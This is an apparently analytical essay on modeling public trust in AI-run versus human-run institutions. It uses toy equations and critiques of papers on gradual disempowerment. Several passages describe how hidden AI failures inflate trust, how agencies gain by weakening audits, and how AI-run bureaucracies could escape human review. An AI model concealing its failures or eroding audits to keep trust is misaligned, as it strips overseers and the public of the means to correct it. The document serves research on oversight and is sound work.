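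People's beliefs about whether AI can learn could make trust in it recover more slowly than trust in humans. The health care review cites two studies in which patients thought that a human can learn from past mistakes but that an AI system cannot grow in the same way. In a model, this belief would reduce the trust gained from good conduct after a failure. But an agency can replace its software overnight, which it cannot do with its staff. Announcing a new version might persuade people to disregard the old one's record, or they might see it as the same system under a new name. None of these experiments tested how people react to a replacement.

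### Who loses trust when an agency's AI fails

When an AI system wrongly stops someone's benefits, the claimant could blame the system, the company that developed it or the agency that chose to use it. Blaming one need not reduce the blame on the others, so trust in each could fall by as much as trust in the agency alone would have fallen after an official's error.

People may not blame the agency much when its AI fails. Kim and Park suggest that people attribute an AI's failures to the system's limitations, not to its designer's intentions or competence, but hold human experts responsible for their own. They proposed this to explain their result and did not test it.

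Other evidence points toward more blame for the agency. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. According to Balepur and colleagues, Purves and Davis found that opaque AI leads citizens to lose trust in the institution using it. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* notes that a failure of competence in one area may also damage unrelated judgments of integrity. A miscalculated payment might then make people wonder what the agency is hiding, and doubts about honesty are harder to resolve than doubts about competence.

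*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment in which people separately rated their trust in a human advisor, an AI assistant and the two as a team, after the advisor either had or had not made an error. The researchers expected an AI that visibly checks the advisor's work to take some of the credit and to reduce the loss of trust after an error. However, the AI in this experiment corrects the human's errors, which is the reverse of the case that matters most for an agency run by AI.

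The missing number, how much trust an agency loses from an AI's error relative to an official's, can decide a model's outcome. Suppose an agency starts with trust of 0.70, each error by an official removes about 8.6% of the remaining trust (0.06 for the first error), and nothing restores trust between errors. Five errors by officials would leave trust at 0.45. If an AI's error removes only 0.3 times as large a share, five AI errors would leave it at 0.61. If the public also blames the agency for using AI, so that each AI error removes 1.2 times as large a share, five would leave it at 0.41.

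It is also unknown whether changes in trust spill over between agencies, as they did between doctors in Eiser and White's experiment. If ten agencies use the same AI system, a failure at one is much better evidence about the other nine than one official's error would be. A modeler should at least test a version in which a failure at one agency lowers trust in all ten.

### Using AI without trusting it more

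More than a billion people now use AI, but people can use it a great deal without deciding whether to trust it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) examined how people use conversational AI and found that they weighed what it let them do against the consequences of a mistake. They were not granting trust for good performance and withdrawing it after errors, as most theories of trust in machines assume.

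Kim and Park's figures show a similar gap. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI at only about 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet they moved almost halfway toward its advice. They rated human experts about as low and followed them about as closely. A modeler who inferred trust from participants' behavior would have got a much higher number than one who asked them.

A simple rule shows how reliance can grow while trust stays the same. Suppose a tool saves time whether or not it errs, and each error takes extra time to fix. If trust is the expected share of correct answers, using the tool pays when

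time saved > (1 − trust) × time lost to an error

If the tool saves 10 minutes and an error adds 20, only people whose trust is above 0.5 will use it. If a faster version saves 16 minutes, everyone above 0.2 will. Someone at 0.3 becomes a regular user without trusting the tool any more than before.

The most useful surveys for a modeler would ask the same people about both their trust in AI and their use of it, for a named task and institution. Surveys of trust in AI go out of date much faster than surveys of trust in parliament, because the systems people have in mind change within months.

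### Trust that rises while performance stays the same

Simply using an AI can also raise people's trust in it. *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* (2026) uses a system dynamics structure called Limits to Success, in which a reinforcing loop drives growth until balancing loops slow it. In the reinforcing loop, people who think the AI performs well feel better about it and use it more, which further improves their impression. The balancing loops come from emotional habituation as the novelty wears off, a sense of distance in the relationship and constraints related to bias. Trust rises, levels off and may later decline, even if the system's performance never changes.

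A one-line equation is enough to show the basic behavior. The numbers here are invented, and use is proportional to trust:

change in trust per week = 0.10 T − 0.125 T²

The first term is the reinforcing loop, and the second is habituation, which grows faster than trust does. Trust that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.38 after 10 weeks, 0.57 after 20 and 0.76 after 40, and settles at 0.80. If the AI gives good answers 60% of the time throughout, the trust gap starts at −0.4 and ends at +0.2. People begin to trust the AI too much in about week 22, without any particular event causing it.

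Anyone who fitted the belief equation to this curve would wrongly conclude that the AI's performance supported a trust level of about 0.8. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by measuring performance independently, or by assigning people different amounts of use and checking whether heavier users come to trust the same system more.

Repeated use of AI may affect more than people's trust in it. Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that routine interactions with AI can make people emotionally dependent on it and change their relationships with each other. The paper's subject is far from government, but if using an AI-run public service similarly drew people away from the human-run one, a model would need to link use of the AI service to trust in both services.

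### Values for a first model

The evidence is enough to set a range for starting trust, and barely enough to set one for the size of a loss of trust. The other values would be guesses. The table gives trial values for an AI-run institution compared with a similar one run by people, with trust on a 0–1 scale.

| Quantity | Trial values for AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting trust | 0.14 lower to 0.04 higher | Averages for four kinds of task in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* |
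| Loss after a visible error | 0.4 to 2.4 times as large | Kim and Park at the low end, Dietvorst and colleagues at the high end |
| Gain after a success | The same | Guess |
| Speed of recovery | Half as fast to twice as fast | Guess |
| Share of the loss that reaches the agency | 0.3 to 1.2 | Guess |
| Effect of use on trust | Zero or positive | Direction plausible, size unknown |

Even the first two rows come mostly from experiments on advisers, which people could ignore. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effects, distinguishes accepting AI as a tool from accepting it as an agent that makes decisions with some autonomy. An AI-run institution is an agent in this sense, and it may have legal power over the people judging it.

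In a sensible first run, the modeler gives the AI-run institution the same values as the human-run one, so that any difference in the results comes from how the two behave. The modeler can then change one row at a time. The share of the loss that reaches the agency is worth testing early because its value isn't based on measurements, and changing it moved final trust by 0.20 in the example of five errors.

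## Putting human-run and AI-run institutions in a disempowerment model

If many institutions hand decisions to AI at the same time, public trust could slow the transfer, speed it up or make no difference, and anyone modeling disempowerment has to decide which to assume. The modeler also has to connect trust to the transfer of power, because the best-known argument about gradual disempowerment leaves out trust and the existing models of trust in AI governance leave out the transfer.

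### An argument without a trust variable

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and so cannot neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

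Governments, for example, need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and officials and judges, who have some discretion in applying the law. If AI generates most of the tax revenue, does most of the policing and drafts most of the laws, governments have less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that get their revenue from oil and can ignore their citizens.

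Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to faster rivals, and a country that keeps human administrators may fall behind one that automates. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that profit to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

The main text of this argument has no equation for trust, and its one simulated example tracks wages as AI takes over tasks. But trust would matter at several points. States rely on most people paying taxes and obeying laws voluntarily, as Kulveit and colleagues note, and people comply more readily with institutions they trust. Officials who fear a public backlash may delegate to AI more slowly. People who trust an AI-run agency may stop checking it.

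Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run bureaucracies to become too complex for people to review without help from more AI. The public might distrust such a bureaucracy because nobody can check it, or trust it because nobody finds its mistakes.

### Trusted most where least checked

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) predicts that the public will trust an AI system that pursues a stated objective, because it looks more impartial than an official who uses personal judgment. People can compare its decisions on simple matters with their own views, but when a matter is too complex for anyone to verify, they have only the appearance of impartiality to rely on. The system therefore "becomes maximally trusted precisely when trust is most dangerous", which Sahoo calls the legitimacy paradox.

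Sahoo offers no data for the paradox, and Purves and Davis found instead that opaque AI reduces trust in institutions. Both could be right. Claimants may resent an agency that gives them no explanation when they ask for one, but they won't resent a miscalculated payment they never learn about. A modeler should therefore separate how opaque an institution seems from how many of its failures become known.

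Sahoo's own equations don't include trust either. They follow human capacity, meaning people's ability to contest and correct what AI systems decide:

capacity next year = capacity × (1 − 0.08 × delegated share − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

If people delegate every decision and leave the capacity unused, it falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. Nothing in the equation can raise it, so if people took back every decision and used their skills daily, capacity would stop falling but never recover.

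This undermines the paper's main conclusion, that disempowerment becomes irreversible. Sahoo finds a point of no return after 40 to 50 years with slow rates of decline, 15 to 20 with medium rates and 8 to 12 with fast ones, and takes this as evidence that such a point exists whatever the rates. But a quantity that can only decline will eventually cross any threshold if a steady share of decisions stays delegated. A modeler who wants to know whether people could regain control has to add a term for training and practice.

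The rates are also doubtful. Sahoo claims that complex cognitive skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice, but the source cited is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The figures 0.08 and 0.09 are therefore best treated as placeholders.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios contain only reinforcing loops. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each loss of human influence leads to the next, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Past technological upheavals did meet opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. The professionals AI now threatens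 may be better placed to organize than the textile workers were.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform worldwide, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and protect workers to different degrees. Opinion may also split within a country, where people whose income depends on AI companies could form a bloc that defends the technology against those who have lost work or autonomy to it.

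The critique is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance. They expect competition to displace those who hold out, and AI-run policing to stop unrest before it grows. They also list remedies such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, though they think limits on AI's influence would mostly delay disempowerment. Jedlička concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The two sides disagree about how strong the opposition would be, and neither gives a rate that a modeler could use.

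A modeler can still act on the criticism by including at least one balancing loop, in which delegation provokes opposition that slows further delegation. Modeling several competing countries separately would show whether resistance in one country survives automation in another.

### When trust and controversy feed each other

Lai and colleagues do make trust a variable. They model the public's trust in AI systems that governments use, together with the intensity of controversy about those systems. Each person's trust depends on other people's trust, on the level that person started with and on current controversies. Controversy has a background level and a fading memory, so one scandal makes the next more likely. For a single average citizen, the equations are

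next trust = a × trust + (1 − a) × starting trust + b × controversy

next controversy = background + fading memory of (α × trust + β × controversy)

Here *a* is how much people follow each other, *b* is the effect of controversy on trust, α is the effect of trust on controversy, and β is how strongly controversy feeds on itself. The memory keeps a fraction γ of its content at each step.

The system is stable if a small disturbance dies out. In technical terms, every eigenvalue of the matrix that links the variables must be smaller than 1 in size, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which a particular pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks at each step. When trust and controversy form a reinforcing loop, the condition for one average citizen is

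(1 − a) × (1 − γ − β) > α × b

with γ + β below 1. On the left is the pull of trust and controversy back to normal, and on the right is the strength of the loop between them. With *a* = 0.65, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, which are within the range that Lai and colleagues simulate, the left side is 0.035. If αb is 0.02, a disturbance eventually shrinks by about 4% per step. If αb is 0.04, it grows by about 1% per step.

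The stability condition does not include the level of trust, so high trust can be fragile, as Lai and colleagues find. A campaign that raises people's starting trust in an AI system also raises the resting level of that trust, but does not change the condition. A survey of current trust would not show whether a system is close to instability, because the public may trust such a system much more than a stable one.

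The weak point is the sign of α. Lai and colleagues describe a loop in which controversy lowers trust and low trust breeds more controversy, which requires both *b* and α to be negative. But they make α positive, so more trust produces more controversy. In the revised version of the paper, they call this a modeling choice. One possible defense is that people who trust a system rely on it more and feel more betrayed when it fails. But if controversy lowers trust, a positive α makes the loop balancing instead of reinforcing, since lower trust then reduces controversy. In the example with αb at 0.04, reversing only the sign of α makes a disturbance shrink by about 21% per step instead of growing slowly.

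An earlier version of the paper has a related problem. To test how strongly controversy can feed on itself, Lai and colleagues made *b* positive for everyone, so that controversies raised trust. The simulation became unstable when β passed about 0.5, and they presented this as illustrating trust collapse, but with those signs trust grows without limit.

The earlier version also called the collapse irreversible, but the revised version withdraws that claim. The equations could not have supported it because they are linear and so have only one resting point. If β fell back into the stable range, trust would return to its old level. A collapse that outlasts its cause needs a second resting level, like the one in the threshold equation for contact between residents and police. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not fitted the model to data.

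### Citizens who can refuse

In the simulation by Balepur and colleagues, residents refuse services from a charity they don't trust. An AI system decides how much each of 15 households should receive, and the charity offers the services over 25 rounds. Each trust update gives equal weight to old trust and new evidence. Within the new evidence, the quality of a household's own services counts four times as much as how evenly the charity treats the neighborhood.

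Whether refusal protects the residents depends on how much the charity values saving resources relative to serving people, which Balepur and colleagues vary. When saving matters most, the AI system offers almost nothing to anyone, trust falls, and the charity scores well by its own measure. Residents' refusal does little harm to such a charity. This is a small version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose influence over an institution once it no longer needs them.

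Giving the AI system information about trust did not reliably help residents. When the charity valued saving and serving equally and initial trust was fairly low, an AI system given each household's trust level served the charity's goals better than one without it, but neither fairness nor trust improved. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the system used the information to skip households likely to refuse. An AI system that instead estimated trust from past refusals usually treated residents more fairly but served the charity's goals somewhat less well.

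Unequal treatment could also go unnoticed in the simulation. Households with no neighbors in the network tended to trust the charity more, because they had nobody to compare themselves with and so always saw their treatment as perfectly fair. Well-connected households were more likely to notice unequal treatment and lose trust.

Neither model makes trust fall faster than it builds. Balepur and colleagues weight good and bad rounds equally. In Lai and colleagues' equation, a rise in controversy and an equal fall change trust by the same amount in opposite directions. Trust can still fall quickly in either model if the news is bad enough.

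The Trust Erosion Dynamics Model sets the ratio of trust loss to trust gain at 5. No measurement supports that figure. Most of the experiments on gaining and losing trust gave ratios between 1 and 2, and the highest was 3.3.

### An illustration with two stocks

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate what would happen if people saw a smaller share of AI's failures as they handed it more decisions. This is one way to make Sahoo's paradox precise.

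The model has one stock for trust in human-run institutions and another for trust in AI-run ones. The delegated share D is the fraction of decisions that AI makes. The true failure rate *f* is the fraction of its decisions that are wrong, and the visible share *v* is the fraction of those failures that the public learns about. Trust in AI-run institutions follows a version of the event equation:

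change in AI trust per year = g × (1 − AI trust) − l × v × f × AI trust

resting level of AI trust = g / (g + l v f)

Let v = 1 − D, because officials who still decide similar cases can recognize a wrong decision, and there are fewer of them as D grows. For human-run institutions, suppose every failure is visible, so trust in them rests at g / (g + l f).

With *g* = 0.1, *l* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.2, the resting level of trust in human-run institutions is 0.63. The table gives the resting level for AI-run ones. The trust gap is that AI-run level minus the share of decisions that are correct. This assumes that trust measures the share people expect to be correct.

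| Delegated share D | Trust if AI fails in 20% of cases | Trust gap | Trust if AI fails in 40% of cases | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | −0.17 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | −0.06 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | +0.09 | 0.81 | +0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.17 | 0.94 | +0.34 |

(At a delegated share of 0, the figure is the limit for an AI system that has only just begun to make decisions.)

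As delegation rises from zero to 80%, trust in AI rises from 0.63 to 0.89, even though the AI has not improved. If its failure rate doubles over the same period, trust still rises to 0.81. Polls would show the institution becoming more popular, but not that the public had gone from trusting it too little to trusting it far too much.

The AI-run institution becomes the more trusted of the two when

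visible share × AI failure rate < human failure rate

If AI fails in 30% of cases and officials fail in 20%, the AI-run institution becomes the more trusted one once it makes more than a third of the decisions. If both institutions share the same strengths *g* and *l*, this threshold stays the same however much more strongly people react to bad news than to good.

The asymmetry does affect how much trust an institution can gain from hidden failures. The gain is larger when people punish visible failures more heavily. Moving from no delegation to 80% raises AI trust by 0.13 when *l* equals *g*, by 0.27 when *l* is three times *g* (as in the table), and by 0.33 when *l* is five times *g*.

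The human-run institution could also get worse as it shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills that AI may soon replace, and officials may also be left with the hardest cases. If the officials' failure rate rose from 20% to 30%, trust in them would fall from 0.63 to 0.53. Trust in AI would be rising at the same time, so it would look as if the public had compared the two and chosen AI.

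### What would break this result

The result depends on failures being easier to hide than successes. If delegation hid both equally, *v* would multiply the gains as well as the losses and cancel out. Trust in AI would then settle at 0.63 for any level of delegation below 100%, though at 80% its time constant would be about 31 years instead of 6.

In some services, failures are probably easier to hide. A claimant who receives a benefit on time knows that the office has done its job, but one who is wrongly refused may assume that the refusal was correct. Failures are more obvious with flood warnings, because everyone notices a flood that came without a warning, while few people think about the warning system on a dry day. A modeler should therefore not apply v = 1 − D to all institutions.

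The visible share could even rise with delegation, because one mistake repeated by an AI system in thousands of cases may be easier to spot than thousands of separate mistakes by different officials. If the visible share rose steadily from 50% with no delegation to 100% with full delegation, AI trust would fall from 0.77 to 0.65 as D went from 0 to 0.8.

Independent audits would weaken the effect. Suppose auditors publish half of the failures that would otherwise stay hidden. At 80% delegation, the visible share of failures rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and trust settles at 0.74 instead of 0.89. If the failure rate doubles, trust falls by 0.15 instead of 0.09, so the public reacts more to a real decline in quality.

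In this model, good audits lower trust, so an agency that wants to be popular has a reason to weaken them. Sahoo warns that AI systems could do the auditing themselves, while formal complaint procedures make the agency look accountable even though complaints almost never succeed. An AI auditor that shares the agency's blind spots would add little to the visible share, even if it checked every decision.

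A rival institution can also expose failures, and it has a motive to publicize them. Suppose human-run offices recheck one AI decision for each decision they make themselves. At 80% delegation, they can recheck a quarter of the AI's decisions. If that reveals a quarter of its hidden failures, the visible share of failures doubles to 0.4, and trust settles at 0.81. But the offices can do fewer checks as delegation grows, and at 95% their checks raise the visible share to only 0.1.

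If a large, visible scandal removes 30% of trust at 80% delegation, trust falls from 0.89 to 0.63, its resting level before any delegation. Nothing else in the model has changed, so trust recovers half the loss in about six years without any reform. The scandal has a lasting effect if journalists and legislators keep investigating afterwards. If they uncover half of the failures that would have stayed hidden, trust settles at 0.74.

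Trust could also fall further than after an ordinary scandal, because the public would learn that the institution had hidden earlier failures. Concealed failures damaged trust most in Eiser and White's experiment, and lies slowed its recovery in Schweitzer and colleagues' game. Exposure could therefore reduce trust more in an institution that is highly trusted because its failures are hidden than in one whose trust reflects its performance.

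### Delegation without trust

So far the delegated share has been an input, but in a full model it would change over time, and it need not follow public trust. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why institutions might delegate to AI regardless of public opinion. AI can work without breaks, and its developers can copy it cheaply. Employers face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions for human workers but few equivalent costs for AI. Governments may also prefer administrators who don't build independent power bases or refuse orders on principle.

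A simple equation can include both trust and cost:

change in D per year = k × D × (1 − D) × [w × (AI trust − human trust) + c]

Here *k* sets the overall speed, *c* is the cost advantage of AI in units of trust, and *w* is how much the people who decide on delegation care about public trust. The factor D × (1 − D) keeps the share between 0 and 1 and makes adoption slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again near the end. It also means delegation has to start above zero.

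Suppose again that AI fails in 30% of cases and officials fail in 20%, and that delegation changes slowly enough for trust to stay near its resting level. When AI makes very few decisions, trust in it rests at 0.53, which is 0.10 below trust in officials. With *w* = 1, delegation then shrinks toward zero if AI has no cost advantage, but grows despite the lower trust if AI has a cost advantage of 0.12.

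Once AI makes more than a third of the decisions, it becomes the more trusted option, and delegation keeps growing even if AI loses its cost advantage. If it loses that advantage when its share is only 20%, delegation shrinks. A temporary subsidy could therefore permanently shift decisions to a worse institution. The one-third threshold comes from the assumption about hidden failures, so evidence against that assumption would also be evidence against the threshold.

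The weight *w* on public trust may fall as delegation rises. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labor has less reason to respond to them, so a model that keeps *w* constant leaves out a central part of the disempowerment argument. Suppose people trust AI 0.10 less than officials, and AI has a cost advantage of 0.05. If *w* is 1, the distrust outweighs the cost advantage and delegation shrinks, but if *w* is 0.4, the distrust counts for only 0.04 and delegation grows.

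Opposition of the kind Jedlička describes would reduce the growth of D, but its strength depends on what people oppose. If they protest against the AI errors they know about, the strength of their protest depends on the number of those errors, which is 100 × f × D × (1 − D) per 100 decisions. With a failure rate (f) of 20% and half of all decisions delegated (D = 0.5), AI makes 10 errors per 100 decisions, and the public knows about 5. At 95% delegation, it makes 19, and the public knows about 1. Protest against errors would therefore peak when AI makes half of the decisions, then fade even as AI makes more errors.

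People notice losing their own jobs even if few of AI's errors become public. If job losses drive opposition to AI, that opposition would keep growing as more work is delegated to AI, and it could stop the process at a late stage. A modeler should test one version in which opposition comes from publicized errors and another in which it comes from job losses. In the job-loss version, the outcome also depends on whether people without work can still put pressure on the state, for instance through strikes or elections. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they can.

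### Tracking the gap

Lai and colleagues treat stable trust as the goal and suggest that governments could protect it through measures such as moderating content and framing AI issues for the public. They also recommend making AI more reliable and transparent. But their model has no variable for how well the AI performs, so preventing a failure and hiding one would look the same in it.

In the two-stock illustration, at 80% delegation and a failure rate of 20%, halving either the failure rate or the visible share of failures raises trust from 0.89 to 0.94. But the trust gap is +0.04 if the AI has improved and +0.14 if the failures are merely hidden. A modeler who counts high trust as a good outcome would rate the two policies equally, and would prefer hiding failures if it cost less.

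To estimate the gap in a real institution, researchers could audit a random sample of its decisions, compare the true failure rate with the rate people expect, and check how many of the failures were already public. Complaints alone are a poor substitute because they can fall either when there are fewer mistakes or when people lose the capacity to contest decisions. Sahoo proposes falling rates of challenge to AI decisions as a sign of lost capacity. Audits can help distinguish the two. If valid complaints fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 decisions while audits find 200 failures per 1,000 both times, the institution has not improved, and the share of failures that lead to a complaint has dropped from 25% to 10%.

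For the delegated share, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Similar counts for public agencies would have to separate cases where an official really decides from those where the official just signs what the AI recommends.

A negative gap is also harmful, because people who trust a good service too little may refuse help they need. And a gap of zero doesn't show that people still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe an efficient, even benevolent state with less crime and better public services, whose citizens can no longer change what it does. If an AI-run government made the right decision in 95% of cases and the public trusted it at 0.95, the gap would be zero even if nobody could overrule it. A disempowerment model therefore needs a separate variable for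 people's ability to reverse decisions, such as Sahoo's human capacity with a term that lets it recover.
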